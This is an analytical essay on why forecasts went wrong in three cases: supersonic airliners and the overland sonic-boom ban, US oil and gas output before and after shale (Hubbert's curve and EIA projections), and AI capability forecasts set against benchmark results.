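Bo Lundberg, who headed Sweden's aeronautical research institute, argued from the early 1960s that people would not tolerate sonic booms and that supersonic airliners would therefore lose their overland routes. William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and published a handbook against the aircraft in 1970. Both men identified the mechanism and the direction of its effect years before the ban, and the FAA's pair of forecasts had already estimated the size of that effect, so the forecasters did not overlook it.

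In 1970 the FAA proposed banning supersonic flight over land. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the FAA adopted the ban. The ban came too late to have directly ended the American programme, but the expectation of it had already made the aircraft less attractive. The FAA now says it adopted the ban because its own tests had caused a public backlash and researchers had not been able to find an acceptable level of boom.

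The programme's failure may have made the ban easier to adopt. *SST's promise of speed and new science may be slowed by ANTI-NOISE*, an article by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, cites a claim that American aircraft companies joined environmentalists in supporting the ban. They had no supersonic airliner of their own to protect, so they had little to lose from keeping Concorde off American overland routes.

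### Fuel, airport noise and cheaper seats

Concorde crossed the Atlantic on roughly as much fuel as a Boeing 747 but carried only about a quarter as many passengers, so it was especially vulnerable when oil prices rose in 1973 and 1974. Suppose a seat on an ordinary airliner costs \$100 to provide, including \$15 for fuel, and a supersonic seat uses four times as much fuel but has the same other costs. The supersonic seat then costs \$145. If the price of fuel triples, the two seats cost \$130 and \$265, so the difference grows from \$45 to \$135. Passengers would have to value their time three times as highly to pay the difference.

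But Concorde lost its most important customers before oil became expensive. Pan American and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, nine months before the oil embargo. Pan American said Concorde had a shorter range, a smaller payload and higher operating costs than wide-body jets. The 747 had entered service three years earlier, and its low cost per seat let airlines sell cheap tickets to far more people. Most of these new passengers cared more about the fare than about saving three hours.

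Airport noise was a separate problem, because engines designed for supersonic flight are loud at take-off. New York's airport authority kept Concorde out of Kennedy airport until late 1977. In 1978 the FAA exempted existing Concordes from its noise limits but said it would not certify any future supersonic aircraft that exceeded the limits for ordinary airliners. The New York ban delayed Concorde on its best route, and the FAA's policy made a successor harder to design. Both had much less effect on the original orders, since most airlines had dropped their options by then.

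A sensitivity test can compare the boom's effect with that of the other causes. The higher forecast of 1,200 was about 86 times the number of Concordes that entered airline service. Closing the overland routes reduces the forecast by a factor of 2.4, to 500, which leaves a factor of 36 that the boom does not explain. The boom accounts for about 20% of the error on a logarithmic scale, but 59% when the error is counted in aircraft (700 of the 1,186 that airlines never bought).

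Both calculations are correct, but the second depends on the order of the corrections. If the forecaster first corrects for costs and everything else, the forecast falls from 1,200 to about 34 aircraft, and the ban then removes only 20 more. The logarithmic share is the same in either order, so it is the better guide if the causes multiply. The causes may not have been fully independent, because overland routes would have let manufacturers spread development costs over more aircraft and charge less for each. The boom's true share could therefore be larger than 20%. Concorde was also smaller than Boeing's design and had a shorter range, so it is an imperfect measure of how many of Boeing's aircraft airlines would have bought.

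The later forecasts in the table are further evidence that the boom was not the main problem. They left out supersonic flight over land, yet no new supersonic airliner entered service by 2010 or 2025. The 1996 industry forecasts assumed an aircraft that met demanding performance targets, and no manufacturer built one. In *Estimation of the Market Potential for Supersonic Airliners*, Liebhardt, Luetjens and Gollnick instead base their forecast on actual worldwide sales of premium tickets, which is more sensible because those passengers already pay extra.

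### Does lifting the ban revive the forecast?

Some advocates still see the overland ban as the main obstacle. The Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, argues that the ban limits manufacturers' market. The Niskanen Center, a policy group, cites market studies that forecast sales of up to 450 supersonic business jets over ten years, and argues that overland flights would help companies learn to build the aircraft at lower cost. But business jets are much smaller than the airliners of the 1960s, so sales on that scale would not show that the old forecasts were right.

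In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) gives the deadline as 3 December 2025, but the agency did not publish a proposal until July 2026. According to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026), the House passed a bill in March 2026 that would also require the FAA to allow overland flights. The bill then went to the Senate.

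The proposed rule would replace the speed limit with a limit on sonic boom pressure of 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground. This is about a fourteenth of the pressure officials planned for the American airliner, and a tenth of the average in the mildest stage of the Oklahoma City tests. The FAA chose this limit because it still lacks data on what level of boom people would tolerate. The rule would therefore allow supersonic flight over land but keep almost all of the restriction on booms.

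The agency expects operators to comply at first by a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air where airliners cruise, so a shock wave bends upwards as it descends. If the aircraft is slow enough, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground. In still air, the highest speed at which this works is roughly the speed of sound at the ground:

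$$M_{\max} \approx \frac{a_{\text{ground}}}{a_{\text{altitude}}} \approx \frac{761\text{ mph}}{660\text{ mph}} \approx 1.15.$$

Wind and temperature change the exact limit, so the pilot needs good weather data along the whole route. Boom Supersonic, an American company, demonstrated the technique with a test aircraft in February 2025.

At 760 mph, the flight from New York to Los Angeles would take about 3.3 hours, saving 70 minutes instead of three hours. A traveller who would have paid \$150 extra to fly on the 1960s design would now pay less than \$60 extra. The 1,200-aircraft forecast assumed full speed over land, so the proposed rule does not recreate the market that the forecast described.

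NASA's experimental X-59 has a long, thin shape meant to keep the shock waves from merging, so that people on the ground hear a soft thump. NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026) reports that the aircraft first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026, reaching about Mach 1.1. A week later it reached its target of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 'Mission Conditions'* (2026). These flights did not show that it was quiet. NASA (2026) had said beforehand that the louder booms of a conventional supersonic aircraft flying alongside would drown out any thump from the X-59.

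NASA plans to fly the X-59 over American towns and ask residents what they think, much as researchers did in Oklahoma City. Even if residents don't mind the thump, the proposed rule would still limit an airliner of this kind to 0.11 psf. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, does not expect to finish its own standard for quiet booms until 2031.

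The FAA expects only a small market at first. It counts two manufacturers actively developing supersonic passenger aircraft, and assumes that five operators will seek permission within five years. It also has to set noise limits for take-off and landing before an airliner can enter service. Airways' *Boeing's Supersonic Dreams* gives 2029 as the planned date for Boom's airliner, Overture. If airlines buy few supersonic airliners even after the aircraft can fly at full speed over land, high operating costs will look like the larger cause of the original failure. Strong sales would be harder to interpret, because engines and materials have improved since the 1960s.

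## American oil and gas: production forecasts before shale

In 2005 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) projected that the country would produce 1.9 billion barrels of crude oil in 2019 and import far more natural gas than it exported. The country produced 4.5 billion barrels and exported more gas than it imported. Nuclear power, newspapers, processors and supersonic airliners all fell short of their forecasts, but American oil and gas far exceeded theirs because companies learned to extract fuel from shale and similar rock that ordinary wells could barely drain. Shale explains the whole error in the official oil projections but only part of the error in the best-known older forecast, by the geologist M. King Hubbert, whose estimate of the country's recoverable oil was too low even when shale oil is excluded.

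### Hubbert's curve

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, reasoned that production of a finite resource must start at zero and eventually return to zero, and that the area under the production curve equals the total ever produced. He estimated that the United States would produce 150 billion barrels of oil in all. Companies had already extracted 52.5 billion, and output was still rising. Output would have to peak in about 1965 to leave enough oil for a long decline. An extra 50 billion barrels, equal to eight giant fields the size of East Texas, would delay the peak only until about 1970.

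He drew these curves by hand, as Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, points out, and adopted a formula later. If $N$ is cumulative production, the formula is

$$N(t) = \frac{Q}{1 + e^{-a(t - t_0)}}, \qquad \frac{dN}{dt} = aN\left(1 - \frac{N}{Q}\right).$$

Here $Q$ is the total recoverable oil, $a$ is the growth rate in the early years and $t_0$ is the year of the peak. Output grows almost exponentially at first, then more slowly as the remaining oil shrinks. It peaks at $aQ/4$ a year, when companies have extracted half of $Q$.

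Given cumulative production and current output, $Q$ determines the rest. The table uses the 52.5 billion barrels extracted by the start of 1956 and the 2.42 billion produced in 1955. The Department of the Interior considered the third value of $Q$ reasonable at the time.

| Assumed $Q$ (billion barrels) | Approximate year of peak | Peak output (billion barrels a year) | Output in 2008 (billion barrels) |
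|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1965 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 1972 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 1984 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Actual | 1970 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

The formula gives nearly the same two peak dates as Hubbert's hand-drawn curves. Doubling $Q$ delays the peak by 19 years, and past data barely constrain $Q$ because all three curves have the same value and slope in 1956.

American oil output peaked in 1970, and by 2008 it had fallen by about half. Hubbert had predicted the peak 14 years ahead, though with the larger of his two totals, 200 billion barrels, rather than the 150 billion he thought most likely. His formula predicted the decline much less accurately. In 2008 the country produced about 70% more oil than the formula gives for 200 billion barrels, and four times as much as it gives for 150 billion.

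Production was also using up Hubbert's totals. Deming puts cumulative production at 239 billion barrels by 2021. Subtracting the annual figures for later years in EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) leaves about 198 billion by the end of 2008, so companies would have passed 200 billion within about two years even without a shale boom. Some of the extra oil came from Alaska, which was not yet a state in 1956 and probably not in Hubbert's total. He had also expected better recovery methods to slow the decline without delaying the peak, which is roughly what happened over those 38 years.

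The method failed much earlier for natural gas. Hubbert expected production to peak at about 14 trillion cubic feet a year around 1970, but production was 18.1 trillion in 1993, long before shale contributed much.

Deming argues that the curve never had much predictive value, because Hubbert himself accepted that production could have several peaks. That seems too harsh on a forecast that got the 1970 peak right, but Hubbert's own paper did contain a warning in the case of Illinois. Output there had peaked early in the century and declined for 25 years. Then, in 1937, companies began using the seismograph to find oil under the glacial deposits that cover most of the state, and production rose to a second peak about four times as high as the first. Hubbert explained this but still drew a single peak for the whole country. His example of a state with a simple rise and decline was Ohio, where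 output in 2019 exceeded the state's 1890s record.

### What conventional wells did after 2008

American crude output rose from 1.83 billion barrels in 2008 to 4.47 billion in 2019. Shale and similar rock supplied roughly a tenth of the total in 2008 and about 63% in 2019. All other wells produced between 1.6 and 1.7 billion barrels in both years, so they contributed almost nothing to the increase. Their long decline had paused, partly because new deepwater projects offset falling output on land.

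This makes it possible to estimate how much of Hubbert's error came from shale. For 2019, the formula with 200 billion barrels gives 0.6 billion, which is too low by a factor of 7.5. Without shale, it would have been too low by a factor of 2.8. Shale accounts for about half of the error on a logarithmic scale and almost three-quarters in barrels. The rest arose because the conventional resource was larger, or easier to recover, than he thought.

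### The official projections

EIA publishes projections every year. Its main projection, the reference case, assumes that laws stay the same and that technology keeps improving along past trends, so the agency describes it as what could happen under those assumptions rather than what will. The table shows what successive editions projected for 2019. Net imports include both pipeline gas and liquefied gas carried by ship, and a negative figure means net exports.

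| Edition | Crude oil (billion barrels) | Natural gas (trillion cubic feet) | Net gas imports (trillion cubic feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.9 | 26.2 | 5.1 |
| 2005 | 1.9 | 22.0 | 7.5 |
| 2008 | 2.3 | 19.4 | 3.9 |
| 2010 | 2.2 | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| 2012 | 2.4 | 24.8 | 0.7 |
| 2014 | 3.5 | 28.2 | −1.4 |
| Actual | 4.5 | 33.7 | −1.9 |

The gas projections became less accurate as the boom approached. The 2000 edition was 22% too low, and the 2008 edition was 42% too low despite eight more years of data. Oil forecasters were also slow to adjust. Oil output in 2013 exceeded the level that the 2012 edition had projected for 2019.

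The 2005 edition projected that much of the imported gas would come by ship, with imports of liquefied gas reaching 6.4 trillion cubic feet in 2025. Instead, the country exported about 15 billion cubic feet a day that year, according to EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), or about 5.5 trillion in total. Cheniere, an American energy company, opened a terminal at Sabine Pass in Louisiana in 2008 to import liquefied gas and began exporting from it in 2016. The 2016 and 2017 editions still projected that the United States would be a small net importer of gas in 2017, but it became a net exporter that year, according to EIA's 2022 review.

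The 2005 edition projected 1.9 billion barrels of oil for 2019, about 16% more than non-shale wells produced that year. Shale therefore accounts for more than the whole underestimate, since the forecasters were slightly too optimistic about everything else. This comparison assumes that conventional wells would have produced the same amount without the boom. They might have produced more, because shale attracted money and drilling rigs that companies could have used elsewhere.

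The gas case is less clear, because the forecasters also badly overestimated conventional gas. Shale supplied about three-quarters of American gas in 2019, and all other sources produced only about 8 trillion cubic feet. The 2005 edition had expected 22 trillion from all sources combined. This overestimate is related to the failure to foresee shale, because cheap shale gas made many other wells unprofitable.

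Prices help rule out stronger demand as the cause of the extra production, since it should have made gas cost more than expected. The 2005 edition forecast that power stations would pay \$7.31 per million British thermal units in 2019, but they paid \$2.88. Companies sold much more gas at a much lower price, which suggests that it had become cheaper to produce.

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) attributes the growth in gas production to longer horizontal wells, better fracturing and higher recovery rates. It also cites early closures of coal plants, new gas export capacity and, for oil, the repeal of export restrictions in late 2015. These changes gave producers more customers, but would have had little effect if there had been no extra fuel to sell.

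The agency also runs alternative cases that assume more plentiful resources and faster technical progress. In some years, gas production exceeded even these cases. Oil production mostly fell between the high and low cases, but it grew faster than projected even in the cases that assumed favourable conditions.

### How shale changed the total

Oil and gas flow into a well through tiny connected pores in the rock. Darcy's law gives the approximate rate of flow:

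$$q = \frac{kA}{\mu}\,\frac{\Delta p}{L}.$$

Here $k$ is the permeability of the rock, or how easily fluid passes through it. $A$ is the area of rock from which the fluid can escape, $\mu$ is the fluid's viscosity, $\Delta p$ is the pressure difference that drives the flow, and $L$ is the distance the fluid travels. Shale can be a million times less permeable than a good conventional reservoir. Drillers can't raise $k$ much in the bulk of the rock, but they can increase $A$ and reduce $L$.

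A horizontal well runs down to the layer of shale, then turns and follows the layer sideways for a mile or more. In hydraulic fracturing, workers pump water, sand and chemicals into the well at a pressure high enough to crack the rock, and the sand holds the cracks open when the pressure falls.

Suppose a layer of shale is 100 feet thick. A vertical well 8 inches wide drilled through it exposes about 210 square feet of rock. A crack 500 feet long and as high as the layer has two faces, which together expose 100,000 square feet, nearly 500 times as much as the well. Drilling 10,000 feet sideways through the shale without fracturing it exposes 100 times as much as the vertical well. A horizontal well with 100 such cracks exposes 10 million square feet, almost 48,000 times as much as the vertical well. If the cracks are 100 feet apart, oil between them has to travel at most 50 feet to reach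 one.

Neither technique alone comes close to making up for a millionfold difference in permeability. But the gains multiply when a company uses both, so someone who had seen each give modest results in shale could easily have underestimated the combination.

Drilling more wells in a conventional field mostly drains the same oil sooner. In Hubbert's formula, that raises $a$ and leaves $Q$ unchanged, so output peaks earlier and then falls faster. Fracturing shale reaches oil that no existing well would have drained. This raises $Q$, because $Q$ includes only the oil that companies can recover, not all the oil underground. Hubbert said that his totals covered oil recoverable "by present techniques", and that companies were recovering only about a third of the oil in their fields.

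He listed about a trillion barrels in American "oil shale", a different resource from the one behind the shale boom. Oil shale contains solid organic matter that has to be heated before it yields oil, while the boom came from liquid oil and gas trapped in rock.

Resource estimates rose once companies showed how much the wells could produce. In 1995 the US Geological Survey estimated that companies could recover about 150 million barrels of undiscovered oil from the Bakken formation in North Dakota and Montana. In 2008 it estimated 3.65 billion, about 24 times as much. Its estimate for gas in the Marcellus Shale, under Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, rose from about 2 trillion cubic feet in 2002 to 84 trillion in 2011. A forecaster who used the best available figure for $Q$ in 2002 would have underestimated what became one of the country's largest gas fields by a factor of 42.

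### Known techniques, little weight

Fracturing and horizontal drilling were both old techniques. Companies began fracturing wells commercially in the late 1940s. In 1976 the federal government began a research programme on gas in the shales of the eastern United States, and in 1980 Congress added a tax credit for gas from unconventional sources. Researchers from the federal programme helped drill a long horizontal well in West Virginia shale in 1986.

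People also knew that the shale contained a lot of gas. In 1980 the National Petroleum Council, an industry body that advises the government, put the amount in Appalachian shale at between 225 and 1,861 trillion cubic feet. Even the low figure equaled more than ten years of American consumption. But the estimate included gas that nobody could extract at a profit, and it was very uncertain, with the high figure eight times the low one.

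Mitchell Energy, a Texas company, drilled its first well in the Barnett Shale near Fort Worth in 1981. It spent most of the next two decades trying to make such wells profitable, and succeeded in the late 1990s by fracturing the rock with a cheaper fluid, mostly water, instead of expensive gels. Devon Energy bought the company in 2002 and combined this kind of fracturing with horizontal drilling. Forecasters preparing the 2005 projections could have known about this, but not whether other shales would behave like the Barnett, or whether oil, which is much more viscous than gas, would flow through the cracks as readily.

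Forecasters also had little reason to distrust their methods. EIA's 2006 *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* showed that projections of crude output had missed by about 5% on average and were too high about as often as too low. Several decades of decline had made the assumption of limited domestic supply look well tested, and forecasters kept it after conditions changed. The political scientist William Ascher calls this error assumption drag. By the 2022 review, the average miss was 19%.

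Some of Hubbert's critics recognized that new technology could increase the amount of recoverable oil. In 1957 the oil economist Richard Gonzalez wrote that estimates of 150 to 200 billion barrels would prove conservative because of better techniques and new discoveries. Two years later the geologist Vincent McKelvey argued that ingenuity could increase resources "to an unpredictable extent". Deming presents both men as vindicated, and they were right about the size of the resource. But neither identified shale or said when output would recover. Putting the 300 billion barrels that Gonzalez cited into Hubbert's formula gives a peak in 1984, so Hubbert's 200 billion would have produced better forecasts for most of the next quarter-century.

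### What prices and credit contributed

High prices helped start the boom. The average price power stations paid for gas rose from \$2.55 per million British thermal units in 1999 to \$9.02 in 2008, which made expensive experimental wells worth drilling. But gas production kept growing after the price collapsed. Oil followed a similar pattern. The international oil price reached about \$115 a barrel in June 2014, and prices then fell by nearly half within months, according to The Daily Upside's *Why Permian Drillers are Embracing ‘Chill Baby, Chill’*. American oil output fell by 6% between 2015 and 2016, but by 2019 it was 30% higher than in 2015. Companies had evidently learned to produce oil more cheaply.

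Borrowed money sped up the growth. Output from a shale well drops steeply in its first years, so a company has to keep drilling to maintain production. Interest rates were very low after the 2008 financial crisis, and many companies spent more on drilling than they earned, covering the difference with money from lenders and shareholders. Without cheap credit the boom would probably have been slower and smaller, though it is hard to say by how much. A forecaster who foresaw the technology but not the cheap credit might still have underestimated output in 2014.

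### Is shale about to peak?

American crude output reached a record 13.66 million barrels a day in 2025, or about 5 billion barrels over the year, according to EIA figures for November 2026 reported in Trend's *Global oil production to rise to 80.87M barrels in 2027* (2026). The EIA expects 13.85 million barrels a day in 2026 and 14.30 million in 2027.

Production growth now responds less to price. EIA expects the international oil price to average \$96 a barrel in 2026, up from \$69 in 2025, because war has disrupted supplies from the Middle East. Yet The Daily Upside reports that output in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, the largest shale region, has risen by only about 1.5% since the Strait of Hormuz closed. Companies and their investors are reluctant to pay for another rush of drilling after the losses of the 2010s.

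Good drilling sites are also getting scarcer. Enverus, an energy research company, expects Permian output to peak in 2033 at about 7.5 million barrels a day, up from 6.8 million now, according to *USA:s skifferboom kan vara över* on the Swedish business site Realtid. Sustaining that level would take an oil price of \$80 to \$100. Scott Sheffield, who founded the shale producer Pioneer Natural Resources, expects total U.S. output to stay flat or fall slightly over the next five years, according to *美頁岩油榮景將告終？* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

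These forecasts depend on the amount of oil that companies can recover from each site, just as Hubbert's did. Marcellus Drilling News' *URTeC Speakers Debate Whether U.S. Shale Industry has Peaked* (2026) reports that productivity has stalled since 2021, which supports the pessimists. But companies still leave more than 90% of the oil in the shale. Chevron's Birlie Bourgeois hopes to recover more with better fractures and with surfactants, which are soap-like chemicals that help release oil from rock. Surfactants have raised productivity by up to 20%. If recovery rose from 8% to 10%, the same rock would yield a quarter more oil, and the peak could come later or be higher than Enverus expects.

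## AI progress: task-by-task forecasts and general-purpose models

In 2016, AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do 32 tasks, such as writing a school essay, folding laundry and winning a mathematics contest. By early 2023, AI systems could do about as many of the tasks as the researchers had expected, but several language and coding tasks had come early, while some games and physical tasks were late. Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 of AI test scores were much too low. The most likely shared cause is that developers began training single large models on huge amounts of text, which gave the models many abilities at once. This explains the direction of the errors better than their size, because the largest error was also partly due to training aimed at mathematics.

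### The 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. The survey's wording, given in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to. Each researcher considered four tasks, chosen at random. Some gave the years by which each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

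| Task | 50% chance by | When systems could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer factual questions that are easy to look up | 2023 | By early 2023 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | By early 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | By early 2023 |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2024 | Not by early 2023 |
| Write a history essay that earns a high grade at school | 2026 | 2023 |
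| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove new theorems worthy of top journals | About 2060 | Unclear in 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by early 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the computer game StarCraft 2 | 2022 | Not by early 2023 |

The entries for early 2023 come from Levermore (2023), who judged that systems had publicly done 10 of the 32 tasks. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. To test whether they had been generally too cautious or too optimistic, he used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome. Their score was 0.21. It worsened to about 0.27 when he made every date 1.5 times as distant, and to 0.29 when he made every date 1.5 times as close.

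The average doesn't show how results varied by type of task. The researchers had given eight tasks at least an even chance of being done by then. Systems had done four of these, but had not done the other four, which were folding laundry and three tasks involving computer games. Systems had also done six tasks that the researchers thought less likely than not. Four of those required written answers or code, and the other two were transcribing speech and generating video of a scene from a new angle.

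Some of these judgements are debatable, and Levermore's 90% range for the total was 7 to 15. He counted the essay as not yet done three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A month later, OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-4, had earned the top grade on an American history exam that includes essays. AI may also have been capable of the game tasks earlier than his count suggests, because he counted only public results and a laboratory could have lost interest in a game.

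The mathematics forecasts were off by decades. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best human scored 90. Those problems were already public, so a new exam would have been a stronger test. The forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026) predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of theorems, the prediction seemed to have failed, but a closer look made this less clear.

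A follow-up survey in late 2019 found that several near-term forecasts had moved earlier, but that newly contacted researchers held similar views about human-level AI to those surveyed in 2016 (Horowitz 2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*). Overall, they gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2060.

### Forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt launched a contest, with \$5,000 in prizes per test, in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four tests. One was MATH, a set of competition problems his group had released, and another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt compared the predictions for June 2022 with the results.

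The forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, but the best system scored about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on recognizing actions in videos, but slower on classifying images altered to fool the system.

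The size of the MATH error depended on luck. Google announced the 50.3% result, up from a previous record of about 7%, on the day the forecasts came due. If they had come due a day earlier, the MATH forecast would have been slightly too high. But later scores confirmed that the forecasters had underestimated progress. The record was 69.6% a year later and 94.8% on 1 January 2025. The latter figure was used to resolve a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett's *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021).

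Steinhardt had also paid a separate group with a good track record to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of their distribution for 2026, so the contest's format and prizes can't fully explain the error.

Forecasters did better once they had seen the jump. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Metaculus users did slightly better than him, but the MMLU result again fell far outside the range given by the contest's forecasters.

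The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. The 169 participants included specialists and superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records on many kinds of questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
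| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The participants underestimated AI, but they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

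Forecasts for 2025 on five AI tests were mostly close, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence forecast the time horizon for software work, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes half the time. By early March, the forecast already looked clearly too low.

### Why separate forecasts erred together

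Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) observe in *Forecasting AI Progress* that most AI forecasts concern a single subdomain of the field. This made sense when laboratories built translation systems from translated sentences and game-playing systems from games, because forecasters could learn little about one from progress on the other.

A language model learns from a more general task. Developers show it text and train it to predict each next word (strictly, a word or part of one). They measure its error by the loss,

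$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The text includes translations, computer programs, exam answers and worked solutions, so a model that predicts all of it well has to pick up some of the skills that produced it. No one needs to collect separate examples for each skill.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. The largest version got almost every two-digit addition right, while the next largest, about a thirteenth of the size, got about half right.

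From 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to improve several abilities again. The model works through a problem at length, and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers. OpenAI reported that its first such model, o1, solved 74% of the problems in a math competition for American high-school students, compared with 12% for an earlier model, GPT-4o. OpenAI also reported that o1 reached the 89th percentile of human competitors in programming contests, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o.

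A shared cause like this makes a large set of forecasts less reliable than it looks. Suppose that the errors in $n$ forecasts each have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The standard deviation of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 10 years and the errors in 32 forecasts are independent, the average will typically be off by 1.8 years. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, it will typically be off by 7.2 years, and adding more tasks will barely reduce the error.

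The superforecasters gave no joint probability for the tournament's four outcomes. Their forecasts for each outcome imply a joint probability of about 1 in 32,000 if the outcomes were independent, but it could have been as high as 2.3% if all four had a single cause.

If general training on text is why some tasks were achieved earlier than forecast, physical tasks should have gained less, and by early 2023 they had. Laundry-folding robots had no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from, and collecting data with a physical machine is slow. Progress on image robustness was also slower than forecast, which fits the same pattern. But these are few cases, and games were late too, even though a program can generate training data by playing them millions of times.

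### How much did general training contribute?

Minerva, a version of Google's general language model PaLM, achieved the record MATH score of 2022. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) reports scores that separate the contributions of the main factors. A model's size is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, it contains.

| Method | 8 billion parameters | 540 billion parameters |
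|---|---|---|
| General model | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| With further training on mathematical and scientific text | 14.1% | 33.6% |
| Also choosing the most common of many answers | 25.4% | 50.3% |

The large general model alone would have scored below the forecast of 12.7%, while the small model with both additions would have scored twice the forecast. General training provided a base that the other methods could improve, but a forecaster who foresaw only larger general models would have badly underestimated the score. The following year's 18-point gain also had more than one cause. Steinhardt attributed about 6 points to a larger and better-trained model, and roughly 8 to training it to write solutions step by step.

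General training explains the MMLU error much better. GPT-4 set the 2023 record without extra training for the test, and Steinhardt found that the gain came mainly from scaling up.

Part of that scaling came from greater spending on computing. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024) estimates the growth in the computation that developers used to train leading models. Even fourfold annual growth gives a 16,000-fold increase over seven years. The 2016 survey described hardware as having become 20 times cheaper in a decade. At that rate, constant spending would buy only eight times as much computation after seven years. A forecaster who expected budgets to stay flat would have missed most of the growth.

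But a comparison between two DeepMind models shows that the way computing was used also mattered. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same amount of computing in training, but Chinchilla was smaller and learned from more text. Gopher scored 60% on MMLU, already above the forecast for June 2022, and Chinchilla scored 67.5%. More than 7 of the roughly 11 points by which the forecast fell short therefore came from using the same amount of computing more effectively. Extra computing would also have improved fewer tasks at once if each task had still needed its own system and data.

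The wording of the 2016 survey explains some of the apparent errors. Researchers asked when AI would have an even chance of being able to write a good history essay gave a median answer of seven years, or 2023, which was about right. Those asked for probabilities within fixed periods put the chance at only 25% within 10 years and 50% within 20, which implies 2036. Wording had an even larger effect on the long-range questions. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but put an even chance of machines being able to do every job 122 years away, although machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job.

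The two versions of the Putnam question imply dates of about 2051 and 2066, but a system reached the standard in 2025, so the question's wording can't explain the error.

Perhaps the tests were also easier than they looked. On a multiple-choice exam with four options, guessing earns 25%, and questions that appear online can end up in the training text. Small changes in the rules also affect scores. Soon after the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own programs scored 84.3% on MATH, but the contest allowed no calculators. However, the problems at the 2025 Olympiad were new, so leaked answers can't account for the gold-medal result. High scores still show less about practical work than they seem to. That is a reason to distrust conclusions drawn from the tests, but it doesn't excuse poor forecasts of the scores.

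### Early arguments for scaling

Before the 2016 survey, Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, criticized forecasts that did not state their assumptions. He urged researchers to treat hardware as an explicit variable and to model how progress in one part of AI affects others. He also noted that more training data could improve performance. He thus described much of what task-by-task forecasts left out, but he did not predict that one kind of model would connect so many tasks, or when it would do so.

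The researchers in the survey knew that computing mattered. Their median estimate was that AI would have made 50% less progress over the previous decade if hardware had become only 5 times cheaper instead of 20. They gave the same median estimate for a decade with half as much progress in algorithms. But the task questions did not cover the possibility that the same system would improve at many of the tasks together.

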